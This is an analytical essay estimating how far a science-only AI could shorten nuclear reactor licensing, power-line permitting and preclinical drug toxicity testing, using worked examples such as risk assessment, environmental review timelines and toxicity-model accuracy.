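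(mass of coolant) × (specific heat) × (rate of temperature rise) = (decay heat) − (heat removed)

In an invented example, a reactor pool holds 1,000 tonnes of sodium. Sodium needs about 1,270 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree, so 10 MW of decay heat would warm the pool by about 28°C per hour if no heat escaped. If air flowing past the vessel carried away 6 MW, the rise would slow to about 11°C per hour. The temperature would peak when the decay heat had fallen to 6 MW.

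Real simulations divide the plant into many small regions and calculate how sodium flows between them. At Kemmerer, hot sodium should rise and cooler sodium sink fast enough to keep the core cool without pumps. The heat would leave through either of two air-cooled systems.

A science-only AI could run thousands of such simulations to look for the combination of faults that gives the highest temperature. But a simulation is good evidence only if somebody has compared it with measurements. TerraPower still has to test how well its air cooling works. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, listed validation of the passive cooling among the issues that need special attention before the plant operates.

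### Calculating the risk

Simulations show what would happen in an accident, and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often such an accident would happen. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a failure of normal cooling, and list the safety systems that should respond. They then multiply the event's frequency by the probability that each system fails.

Suppose that normal cooling fails once in ten years, and that each of two backup systems has a one in a thousand chance of not working. If the backups fail independently, the frequency of losing all cooling is

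0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per year

or once in ten million years. But the two systems might share a weakness. If 5% of the faults that disable one backup also disable the other, the frequency is about

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 per year

or once in 200,000 years, which is fifty times as often. Much of the skill in a PRA lies in finding such shared weaknesses. An AI that could search every drawing for a common power supply, valve type or flood path might find some that people miss.

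Kemmerer is the first US power reactor whose whole safety case is based on this kind of analysis. The results determine which accidents the plant must withstand and which parts need the strictest quality standards. TerraPower's probabilistic risk assessment for the permit covered faults inside the plant but left earthquakes, fires, floods and high winds for the operating licence. In that assessment, the greatest risk of a radioactive release came from handling fuel.

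The AI would also need failure probabilities for the calculation, and computing cannot make up for a lack of operating experience. Analysts have plenty of data on pumps and valves, but the NRC staff note that there is less experience modelling the reliability of passive parts such as vessels and pipes, on which a plant like Kemmerer depends heavily.

### The operator in the calculation

Some sequences in a PRA depend on what the operators do, so an otherwise technical calculation has to include a model of human behavior. In human reliability analysis, analysts assign each task an error probability, just as they assign a failure probability to a valve.

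SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts with a probability of 0.01 that operators will misdiagnose a problem, or 0.001 that they will make a mistake in carrying out an action. Analysts then multiply this by factors for the conditions. For a diagnosis, high stress doubles the probability, poor training multiplies it by 10, and extra time divides it by 10. With all three, the result is

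0.01 × 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02

If the operators have barely enough time, the last factor is 10 instead of 0.1 and the product is 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. When at least three conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H corrects for this by using pF / (p(F − 1) + 1), where p is the starting probability and F is the combined factor. Here F is 200, which gives about 0.67.

This probability can change how regulators treat an accident. Suppose the plant in the earlier example has a third cooling system, and operators must recognise that they need it and switch it on. Losing all cooling then also requires an operator error. If the operators have time to spare, the error probability is 0.02 and the frequency falls from 5 in a million per year to 1 in 10 million. If they are short of time, the probability is 0.67 and the frequency falls only to about 3.3 in a million. The licensing method that TerraPower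 used generally leaves out accident sequences rarer than about 5 in 10 million per year, so the plant's designers would have to plan for this accident only if the operators were short of time.

A table of multipliers is a very crude model of human behavior and wouldn't help an AI manipulate anybody, but it still predicts what people will do, so a strict ban would cover it. The AI can easily work without the table, because it doesn't need to know how likely the operators are to fail. It can calculate that the sequence stays below the cut-off as long as they fail less than one time in ten, and human analysts can judge whether that is realistic. The AI can also calculate how long the operators have to act, since that depends on how fast the sodium heats up.

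Designers can reduce the problem further by giving operators less to do. The advisory committee noted that Kemmerer's safety features give long coping times without operator action or outside power. People would still maintain the plant and move its fuel, so a full risk assessment can't leave them out.

### Tests that computation can't hurry

As nuclear fuel burns, it swells, releases gas and can react with the metal tube around it, called the cladding. To qualify a new fuel, developers have to irradiate samples until the samples have released as much energy as the fuel will in normal use, then cut them open.

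If each kilogram of fuel in a test has to release 100 megawatt-days of energy and produces 60 kilowatts, the irradiation takes 100,000 / 60, or about 1,670 days. That is more than four and a half years, not counting reactor shutdowns or the time the samples need to cool before examination. Experimenters can shorten this by running small samples at higher power, but that can change the temperatures inside the fuel, so they have to show that the results still apply. AI can help choose which samples to test and predict how they will behave, but it can't make a sample age faster at the same power.

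Kemmerer's fuel is a metal alloy of uranium and zirconium in steel cladding. EBR-II, an earlier sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, ran on similar fuel for many years, so Kemmerer needs far less new data than a reactor with an unfamiliar fuel would.

TerraPower has other tests to finish. Its application lists seven areas of research and development, which include the grapple that moves fuel inside the vessel, the long-term behaviour of structural materials, and what happens if sodium leaks into the molten salt. The salt problem could change the design of the heat exchangers. The NRC has asked for annual reports on the salt and materials work, and for geological maps of the foundations, which TerraPower can't make until it has dug the holes.

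All seven programmes should end before construction does, so their length alone should not delay the opening. A bad result late in construction still could, since TerraPower might have to replace equipment it had already installed. Better predictions could save time by preventing such surprises.

### AI tools for licence documents

Licensing also requires extensive paperwork. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could write part of it at Idaho National Laboratory. According to the project's published abstract, some recent licensing efforts took hundreds of thousands of staff hours.

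The team used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a safety analysis for an invented gas-cooled reactor in a real test facility. Specialists who reviewed the chapter estimated that the tool would roughly halve the time needed to write the analysis, but nobody timed the work with and without it. The draft contained serious mistakes. The source documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the draft said 10,500. It also put the reactor's thermal power at 600 MW, although the facility can hold no more than 20 MW, and described emergency cooling equipment that the design did not have.

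Part of the problem was the tool's language model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. On one section of the chapter, the tool averaged 2.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both newer models also gave the correct leak rate. Stronger models have appeared since, so such mistakes should become rarer.

In a second demonstration, an AI tool from the company Everstar took about a day to write a 208-page licence chapter that would typically take a team four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). That time covers only the drafting, since experts had already written the safety documents the tool worked from. A reviewer judged the chapter to be of the quality expected of a first version. The tool also had some difficulty telling a safety limit from a normal operating range. If a pump may run at up to 500°C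 but normally runs between 350 and 400°C, confusing the two could make a safe plant look unsafe or hide a real problem.

The chapter restates material from the Department of Energy's system for approving test reactors in the form the NRC requires. Such conversions may become more useful because a new NRC rule makes it easier for applicants to rely on earlier approvals by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The Department of Energy says only that AI "could one day" help shorten the time to deployment.

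*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects that an AI system would cut the regulator's review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. Government and industry would first have to adopt the system, and the Department of Energy's team is still seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing.

Other researchers have focused on traceability. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear warn that ordinary language-model tools can write text that the applicant's own documents don't support. They propose a system that retrieves the evidence first and treats it, rather than the language model, as the authority. This would suit a science-only AI, because people can check each number against its source. But the checking should be independent, because if the developer and the NRC used the same model, it might repeat its own mistake when reviewing the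 document.

### The 18-month deadline

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including a limit of 18 months for new reactors (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

The NRC had not made that limit binding by late 2026. The order requires a final decision within 18 months of the first required step, but the NRC has adopted 18 months only as a target for finishing the safety evaluation, counted from the day it accepts an application. It says it will address the order's stricter deadline in "a future rulemaking". The start and end points matter, as at Kemmerer, where the safety evaluation took about 18 months from acceptance but the permit came more than 23 months after filing. TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

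The wider rewrite of the NRC's rules is also late. In March 2026 the NRC expected to meet the order's timetable, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027, according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The main rule on reactor licensing was due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

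The NRC is already trying to shorten hearings for people who object to a licence. These often took years, and it now aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months. They will start while the staff are still doing their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This wouldn't have sped up Kemmerer's licensing, because nobody asked to intervene. The NRC is also limiting the advisory committee's reviews to new or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

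Critics worry that faster reviews will be weaker. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the president's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this and told Reuters the NRC would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

The Kemmerer review partly supports Nieh's view. The staff's questions about earthquakes led TerraPower to change how it classifies and protects some equipment, so the shorter schedule did not reduce the review to a formality. But the staff deferred many of the hardest questions to the operating licence stage, as the two-step process allows. By then the company will have spent heavily on the plant, and the pressure to approve it will be greater. It's too early to say whether the faster process misses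 problems that a slower one would have found.

An AI that produced complete, well-checked calculations before filing could shorten a review without weakening it, because NRC staff would spend less time waiting for missing information. But if the NRC treated 18 months as the normal length of a review and used all of it, better evidence would save no time at this step.

### How much of the time is technical

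| Step | Main kind of time | What a science-only AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and reports before filing | Technical work and human-facing work | Most of the calculations |
| Accident simulation and PRA | Technical work, except for operator errors | Nearly all, if people supply the error probabilities |
| Fuel, material and component tests | Physical waiting time | Choose better tests and predict problems |
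| Drafting and tracing documents | Mostly technical work | Link claims to evidence and find inconsistencies |
| NRC staff's safety review | Technical work, then a human decision, under a target date | Check the calculations |
| Advisory committee, hearing and Commission vote | Human-facing work and procedural clocks | Supply technical answers |
| Construction | Physical waiting time, with contracts to negotiate | Some savings from better design |
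| Operating licence | The same mix as the permit | The same tasks, with the final design |

TerraPower's nine years consist of roughly two years before filing, 20 months from filing to the safety evaluation, three months from the evaluation to the permit, and five years of construction. The time before the safety evaluation is about 41% of the total, so a science-only AI could make the project at most 1.7 times as fast, even if all that time were technical work. The actual limit is lower because the period also included meetings, decisions and waiting for other people. If about half of it was technical, the technical share is about a fifth of the total, and instant analysis would cut the nine years to a little over seven.

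This estimate assumes that TerraPower can obtain its operating licence while it builds, so the second review adds no time. It also applies to the first plant of its kind. A second plant with the same design could reuse most of the evidence, leaving less work for an AI to speed up.

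## Winning approval for a long-distance power line

SunZia is a 550-mile power line from central New Mexico to south-central Arizona. It serves a 3,650 MW wind farm, and about two-thirds of the electricity goes on to California, according to the Miami Herald. The wind farm began full operation in June 2026. The project took 20 years, according to Herschander's *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built* (2026), and most of that time was spent getting permission. Developing and permitting the route took 17 years, while design and construction took six, according to ASCE's *SunZia wind and transmission project brings sustainable power to southwest US* (2025). The total exceeds 20 because some of the design work overlapped with the permitting.

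### Twenty years of approvals

The line crosses federal, state and private land, so its developers needed approvals at every level of government and agreements with landowners. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages about 174 miles of the final route, led the federal review. Most of the dates below come from three sources: the BLM's *Record of Decision* (2023); *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a timeline by the office of Senator Heinrich, one of the project's main supporters; and *Tohono O'Odham Nation v. United States Department of the Interior* (Bennett, 2025), an appeals court opinion in one of the lawsuits.

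| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | SouthWestern Power Group starts planning the line |
| 2008 | SunZia applies to the BLM for a right-of-way |
| May 2012 | The BLM publishes a draft environmental review; the Defense Department withdraws its support for the route |
| June 2013 | The BLM publishes the final review |
| January 2015 | The BLM approves a 515-mile route |
| September 2016 | The BLM grants the right-of-way |
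| September 2018 | New Mexico's regulators reject the state application |
| March 2020 | SunZia asks the BLM to change the route |
| November 2022 | Arizona's regulators approve the changed project |
| May 2023 | The BLM approves the new route |
| September 2023 | Construction starts |
| January 2024 | Two tribes and two conservation groups sue the federal government |
| June 2026 | The wind farm and line are in full operation |

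Pattern Energy, the wind farm's developer, bought the line in July 2022, four months before the unanimous vote in Arizona (Western Resource Advocates, 2022).

SunZia took this long despite special treatment. In 2011 the Obama administration chose it as one of seven transmission projects for faster federal review. In July 2021 it joined a second federal programme, in which a steering council tracks each permit. The Permitting Dashboard's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2021) lists all six federal reviews as complete on 24 August 2023.

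### The missile range

SunZia's longest dispute was with the US military. White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico flies drones and missiles at very low altitude, and it sometimes uses extra land to its north, which the original route crossed. In May 2011 the Defense Department accepted the route on condition that SunZia move part of it farther north. The range kept arguing for other routes, and a year later the department withdrew its acceptance because the line might interfere with missile tests.

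Engineers fairly quickly answered the technical question of how a power line affects a missile test. In September 2013 Heinrich asked the department to commission a study from its research centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which finished it by March 2014. In May the department and the BLM agreed that SunZia would bury five miles of the line.

A science-only AI might have done the six-month study in days. But 16 months had passed between the department's reversal and Heinrich's request for a study, and the compromise did not last. From late 2017 to 2019, SunZia and the department discussed moving the line again, because the range wanted room to test new weapons and burying cables was expensive. The route SunZia proposed in 2020 avoided the northern area, partly by following Western Spirit, a line that didn't exist when the BLM chose the first route.

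New Mexico's refusal looks more like a failure of preparation. The state's regulators rejected the application 4–0 because it did not give the route precisely enough or show that the line would comply with land-use rules, according to Mondaq's *New Mexico Public Regulation Commission Denies SunZia's Proposed $2 Billion High Voltage*. A hearing examiner had found that the developers had not properly researched the zoning along the route (The Durango Herald's *Regulators*). A science-only AI could list every zoning rule along a route, since that doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. But it couldn't have settled the route while SunZia and the Defense Department were still discussing it.

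### How an environmental impact statement works

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, a federal agency has to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. The lowest level of review is a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks and covers types of project that don't normally cause significant harm. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. The next level is an environmental assessment, which has a one-year limit. Projects likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement (EIS), which has a limit of two years, or three in extraordinarily complex cases.

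SunZia needed one environmental impact statement for its original route and another for the changes. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) began the second on 4 June 2021 by publishing a notice of intent, which opened a 30-day scoping period when anyone could suggest what the agency should study. The BLM then worked out alternative routes and assessed how each would affect wildlife, views, historic sites and land use. It met other federal agencies every week in the months before it drafted the statement.

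At the end of April 2022, the BLM published the draft and gave the public 90 days to comment. It revised the text, responded to the comments and published the final EIS on 17 February 2023. Opponents then had 30 days to protest against a related change to the BLM's land-use plan. Nine did so, without success. On 16 May the BLM issued its record of decision, which approved the new route. The Fish and Wildlife Service had meanwhile assessed the effects on endangered species, and the BLM had consulted tribes and state officials about historic places.

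The procedural clocks for scoping, comment and protest came to 150 days, about a fifth of the time from notice to decision.

The latest official figures are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For statements that agencies finished in 2024, the median time from notice of intent to final EIS was 2.2 years, compared with 3.6 years in 2019, and 41% were finished within two years. Of the 1,903 statements since 2010, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These figures include any time when work had stopped, so they overstate how long the analysis itself takes.

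SunZia's first EIS took about four years, and the decision came 19 months later, compared with a median gap of 2.8 months. The military dispute continued for most of those 19 months. The later EIS took just over 20 months, less than the median, and the decision followed three months later. This EIS was probably quicker because it built on the earlier analysis. Zapatka and Landau found that statements that build on an earlier, broader one are generally faster, although they did not count the time spent on the broader one.

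The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. SunZia's later EIS fits that view, since it took less than a tenth of the 20 years, but the first EIS fits it less well.

### What held the line up

| Work | When | Was it on the critical path? |
|---|---|---|
| First EIS | 2009 to June 2013 | Yes |
| Dispute with the missile range | 2011 to 2014, then late 2017 to 2019 | Yes, for much of that time |
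| New Mexico's approval | Refused in September 2018, granted later | Probably not, since the route was still under discussion |
| Request for a new route, and its EIS | March 2020 to May 2023 | Yes |
| Agreements with landowners | Throughout | Partly, since they led to changes in the route |
| Detailed electrical design | Largely alongside the approvals | Mostly not |
| Consultation with tribes | From 2009, and still in dispute in 2025 | Only for a few weeks in November 2023 |
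| Lawsuits | From January 2024 in the tribes' case | No |
| Construction | September 2023 to June 2026 | Yes |

The BLM's approval required SunZia to obtain every other permission along the route, including those from private landowners, before it could get a full notice to proceed with construction. Trouble securing private land was one reason for the 2020 changes, and the final route includes a detour around two homes.

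If all the time spent on both statements and the six-month missile study counts as technical work, the technical share is about 6.2 of the 20 years, or 31%, and instant analysis would make the project at most 1.45 times as fast. That estimate is generous, because those years also included public meetings, comment periods and arguments between agencies. If half of that time was technical, the share is about 15%, and a science-only AI would have cut the 20 years to about 17.

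Better engineering at the start could have saved a little more time. SunZia's 2020 request also covered about 40 miles of local route changes, new access roads and a different site for a converter station, partly because engineers had refined the design since 2016. An AI that produced a near-final design in 2008 might have avoided some of these changes. The BLM would still have had to review the new route around the missile range.

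### Cranes, noise and public comments

Many of the studies inside an EIS are well suited to a science-only AI. SunZia's developers studied sandhill cranes, for example, and used the results to move the line and to plan lighting that makes it easier for birds to see. A simple model of the risk is

collisions = (flights across the line) × (share at wire height) × (chance of a hit)

In an invented example, 20,000 cranes cross the line twice a day for 100 days each winter, making 4 million crossings. If 2% are at wire height and one in 10,000 of those ends in a collision, about eight birds hit a wire each winter. On a different route, where only 0.5% of crossings are that low, about two do. People can check such a model by counting birds.

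The AI can also calculate how loud the line's hum would be at every house on the route, but only the people who live there can say whether they would put up with it. The sound from a long line falls by about 3 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a high-voltage line that produces 50 decibels at 50 metres produces about 44 at a house 200 metres away.

Public comments are harder to divide. During scoping for the later EIS, the BLM received 186 submissions, which its reviewers split into 835 comments and sorted by subject. They marked 137 as about wildlife, 101 as about alternatives, and 167 as outside the scope of the review. Suppose a rancher writes that the line will frighten the cattle and spoil the hill where a parent is buried. The first complaint is a claim about animals that a science-only AI could examine. Dealing with the second requires at least a simple model of the rancher's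 mind, to understand what the hill means to the rancher and what would count as a remedy.

Leaving this work to people would add very little time. At five minutes each, 835 comments take about 70 hours. The BLM published its report on the comments in July 2021, the same month the scoping period ended.

PermitAI, a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is trying to speed up federal permitting with AI. It has collected more than 120,000 NEPA documents from 60,000 reviews by over 60 agencies and converted them to a standard machine-readable format. Zapatka and Landau, who used this collection for their study, note that agencies had previously kept the documents in scattered databases, often in formats that computers couldn't read, and that records from several important agencies are still incomplete.

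With such a collection, an AI could find earlier surveys of the same species or check whether two agencies used different figures for the same river. But a final EIS usually prints the public's comments alongside the agency's responses, as SunZia's did. A system trained on thousands of these could learn which objections agencies yield to, the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. Developers of a science-only AI would do better to remove the comments and keep the surveys.

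### New wires on existing towers

Better engineering can sometimes make a human-facing step unnecessary. The best example is replacing the wires on an existing line, which can carry more power without a new route. Current heats a wire until it loses heat to the air as fast as it gains it:

I² × R = k × (wire temperature − air temperature)

Here I is the current, R is the wire's resistance and k measures how easily the wire sheds heat. Ordinary wires have a steel core that expands when hot, so the line sags. Suppose an old wire has to stay below 75°C on a 35°C day, and a new one with a carbon-fibre core can run at 180°C. The permitted temperature rise goes from 40 to 145 degrees, or 3.6 times as much. If R and k stay the same, the current can increase by a factor of the square root of 3.6, or about 1.9. At full load, the line would also lose 3.6 times as much energy to heat.

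This avoids most negotiations with landowners because the towers stay where they are, and a small project might qualify for a categorical exclusion. The owner still has to schedule a time to switch the line off and persuade someone to pay for the work.

The method also adds little capacity to alternating-current lines hundreds of miles long. On those lines, the phase angle between the two ends usually limits the power before heat does, and new wires barely change the reactance, which depends mainly on the line's length and the spacing between its wires. New wires work best on shorter, congested lines.

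SunZia tried a related idea at Sevilleta National Wildlife Refuge in New Mexico. The BLM had ruled out crossing the refuge in 2013 because the deed to the land prohibits commercial uses. But two older power lines already crossed it, on strips 100 and 50 feet wide, and SunZia later proposed rebuilding them so that its own lines could fit in the same strips. Local conservation groups supported this because it disturbed less new land. The redesign made the route possible, but the owners of the older lines would still have to ask for extra space during construction, the Fish and Wildlife Service would have to agree, and the BLM still prepared a full EIS.

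### Why consultation matters in itself

The tribes' dispute with the government is the best evidence that consultation, though it can cause delay, also gives the agency information it needs. SunZia runs through the San Pedro Valley in Arizona, which is important to the Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and others. According to the complaint, the BLM had known this since 2009. The tribes regard the valley as a traditional cultural place, which is a place that matters to a living community because of its beliefs, customs or practices. An archaeologist could survey the ground under every tower, find nothing, and still miss this. The information exists only in what people believe and remember, so the agency has to ask them.

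The BLM's 2018 draft inventory of historic places did not include the valley as a whole. In August 2023 the agency promised to consider the valley in a later plan, but the next month it allowed construction there to start. After the tribes objected, the agency suspended work in early November, then let work resume later that month. It said the tribes had raised the matter too late, after many years of work on the agreement. The tribes sued in January 2024. A district court refused to stop construction and later dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it in May 2025.

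The appeals court found only that the tribes' claim was plausible, not that the government had broken the law. By then, SunZia's lawyer had told the judges that much of the line in the valley was finished. The tribes could still seek measures to reduce the harm, but it was too late for the consultation to influence where the line went. The Tohono O'odham Nation's chairman, Verlon Jose, said the Nation supports clean energy "when it is done the right way", according to Chairman Terry Rambler's *Ruling Acknowledges Cultural Importance of San Pedro Valley Region*.

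Consultation also matters apart from the information it provides, because people who will live with a power line have a claim to take part in the decision. If a planner correctly predicted that a community would agree and so skipped the meeting, the community would still have a fair complaint. This limits every kind of AI. Neither a science-only system nor one with an excellent model of the tribes could have consulted them on the BLM's behalf.

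None of this justifies taking 17 years. Much of the delay came from agencies that disagreed with one another or changed their minds, and the tribes still hadn't had the consultation they were promised. Consulting the tribes earlier and more seriously might have taken less time overall.

Reviews that are too quick may also end up in court more often. The R Street Institute (2021) reported that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to be sued as other agencies, and that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. These are only correlations, and the agencies handle very different projects. The lawsuits against SunZia did not delay construction. The tribes' appeal ended 16 months after they first sued, and an Arizona court rejected a separate challenge to the route in June 2024 (Culp, *Arizona Court of Appeals Rules in Favor of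 ACC*, 2024). Pattern had already secured $11 billion in financing by then (Fortune, *The biggest clean energy project in U.S. history just raised $11 billion*, 2023).

### Permitting law in late 2026

NEPA is still in force, but the federal government has removed the common rules for applying it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made this final on 8 January. The law firm Pillsbury says federal agencies now rely mainly on their own procedures, and notes renewed interest in Congress in changing NEPA itself. In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the effects that a review must cover, as ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* explains. The council issued revised guidance on categorical exclusions in April 2026 (LexBlog's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical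 Exclusions*). A law of July 2025 also lets developers pay 125% of the expected cost of a review to get an EIS within a year.

These changes should shorten federal reviews, but they also leave less for a science-only AI to speed up, because a narrower review needs less analysis. They don't change the duty to consult tribes, which comes from a separate law, or the powers of state regulators and landowners. A government can also still delay projects it dislikes. The Trump administration has slowed permitting for renewable energy, especially wind, so a project like SunZia could now face a long wait however quickly its developers finished the studies.

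## Predicting whether a drug candidate is toxic

Before a company can test a new drug in people, it has to collect evidence that the drug is unlikely to harm them. Most of this evidence comes from studies in cells and animals, the longest of which takes two years. Software can predict some of the results in seconds from the drug's chemical structure. These predictions concern the human body, not the mind, so the default ban on human models doesn't cover them. They save time only if they replace studies that delay the trials.

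### Which studies hold up the first human dose

Human trials usually have three phases: small safety trials (phase 1), early tests of whether the drug works (phase 2) and large trials to confirm it (phase 3). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the safety studies that each phase requires in *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010). This guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It specifies only how long the repeated-dose studies must last, so the lengths given below for other studies are typical.

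| Study | Length | Deadline | Holds up the first dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system | Days to weeks | First human dose | Yes |
| Gene mutation test, usually in bacteria | Days to weeks | First human dose | Yes |
| Test for chromosome damage | Weeks | First trial with repeated doses | Only if the first trial repeats doses |
| Short repeated dosing in a rodent and a non-rodent | 2 weeks | Trials of up to 2 weeks | Yes |
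| Long repeated dosing in both species | 6 months in rodents, 9 in non-rodents | Trials of more than 6 months | No |
| Fertility and fetal development | Weeks to months | Mostly phase 3 | No |
| Development before and after birth | Several months | Application to sell the drug | No |
| Cancer study in rats | 2 years | Application to sell the drug | No |

The long studies can run while people are taking the drug in early trials. In some circumstances, a company can start a longer trial with only three months of animal data, provided it has the results of the long studies before anyone takes the drug for more than three months.

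The wait for the first trial is longer than the two weeks of dosing. Companies often dose the animals for four weeks, and it usually takes longer than that to make enough of the drug, examine the animals' tissues and write the reports. Suppose, for illustration, that all of this takes 12 months and an AI could do three months of that work, mainly choosing doses, analysing results and drafting. The technical share is then 25%, and the first human dose could come at most 1.33 times as fast.

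One of the calculations sets the starting dose. For one type of short trial, if no more than one of the two species showed toxicity, the guideline suggests giving people about a fiftieth of the exposure that caused no harm in animals. If that exposure was 100 units, somebody has to work out which human dose produces 2 units. That requires predicting how quickly the human body absorbs and clears the drug, which is a good problem for a science-only AI.

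Companies can get some human data sooner by giving people a microdose, which is at most 100 micrograms and at most a hundredth of the smallest dose that has any effect. A single-dose study in one animal species is enough to support it. A microdose can show where a drug goes in the body, but it is too small to reveal most toxic effects.

### How the predictions work

The oldest prediction programs look for structural alerts, which are parts of a molecule that chemists associate with a particular kind of harm. One example is a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) attached to an aromatic ring, which cells can turn into products that damage DNA. Other programs fit a statistical formula to properties such as a molecule's weight and how well it dissolves in fat. Both kinds are called structure–activity models, or QSAR models.

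Read-across predicts a chemical's effects from test results for similar chemicals. A common measure of similarity, the Tanimoto score, is

(features both molecules have) / (features either molecule has)

If one molecule has 40 features, another has 35 and they share 30, their similarity score is 30/45, or about 0.67. Suppose a new compound resembles two tested compounds, a toxic one with a score of 0.8 and a safe one with a score of 0.4. A simple vote weighted by these scores gives a 0.8/1.2, or about 67%, chance that the new compound is toxic.

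However, small differences in structure can greatly change a drug's toxicity. Tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, can cause severe liver damage, while the closely related entacapone is much safer.

Many newer models are graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describe it, and the network repeatedly updates the list:

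new values = f(old values, sum of the neighbouring atoms' values)

After three rounds, each atom's values depend on everything within three bonds of it. The network then combines all the atoms' values into a single prediction. Training adjusts f until the predictions match the known results, so nobody has to write down the structural alerts.

A model can also use measurements from an organ chip, a small device in which liquid flows past living human cells. For example, it might combine a molecule's structure with the change in how much protein liver cells on the chip make. These measurements reflect what the drug does to living tissue, but liver cells on chips tend to lose function over time, according to *Organ-on-a-chip meets artificial intelligence in drug evaluation*, although flowing liquid and other types of cell can help.

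### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

A test's sensitivity is the share of toxic compounds it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe compounds it clears. Suppose a company screens 1,000 compounds, 20% of which are toxic, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

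Two-thirds of the flagged compounds are toxic, compared with about 5% of the cleared ones. Losing 80 safe compounds matters little to a company that still has 720 others, but a false alarm about its only remaining candidate could end the project.

The results also depend on the base rate, the share of compounds that are toxic. If only 1% are toxic, the same test flags 8 toxic compounds and 99 safe ones, so more than nine out of ten flagged compounds are safe.

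Most models give each compound a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more toxic compounds but flags more safe ones. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic compound scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

### Results on unfamiliar molecules

The Tox21 challenge of 2014–2015 is one of the best-known public tests of toxicity prediction. Competitors trained models on 12,060 compounds and predicted the results of 12 laboratory tests for 647 others, many of which had no close relatives in the training data. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann et al., 2025) compares newer methods with the 2015 winner on the original test compounds.

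| Method | Type | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTox, the 2015 winner | Group of neural networks | 0.846 |
| Self-normalizing network (2017) | Single neural network | 0.844 |
| Random forest | Many decision trees | 0.829 |
| Chemprop | Graph neural network with added chemical properties | 0.815 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Graph neural network | 0.811 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General language model with no training for the task | 0.703 |

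None of the newer methods beat the winner from ten years earlier. Progress had been hard to measure because later versions of the dataset used different test compounds, and one version counted missing results as "not toxic". The comparison leaves out the strongest language models of 2026, which might do much better than GPT-OSS.

The specialised models in the table learned only from chemical structures and laboratory results, so even the strictest ban, which removes all human-written text, would allow them.

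More recent results on other datasets are similar. *ToxLens* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.831 for mutagenicity and 0.887 for liver injury, slightly below published scores for versions of Chemprop (0.850 and 0.899). Its model also scored 0.805 for predicting whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. But six molecules appeared in both the development and test data for hERG, so that score is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on new drugs.

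New drugs often differ from the molecules a model was trained on, which can make its predictions much less accurate. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) tested this with lipophilicity, or how readily a molecule moves from water into fat. The typical error was 0.514 on familiar kinds of molecules and 0.843 on the least familiar fifth. Lipophilicity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so these errors mean the predictions were off by factors of about 3 and 7.

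The same work included a much easier problem, predicting a molecule's weight. When the test molecules were heavier than those in the training data, the typical error rose from about 5 to 39 units. A molecule's weight is exactly the sum of its atoms' weights, so the model had evidently not learned the rule. A more general science-only AI should avoid that mistake, but toxicity has no such simple formula.

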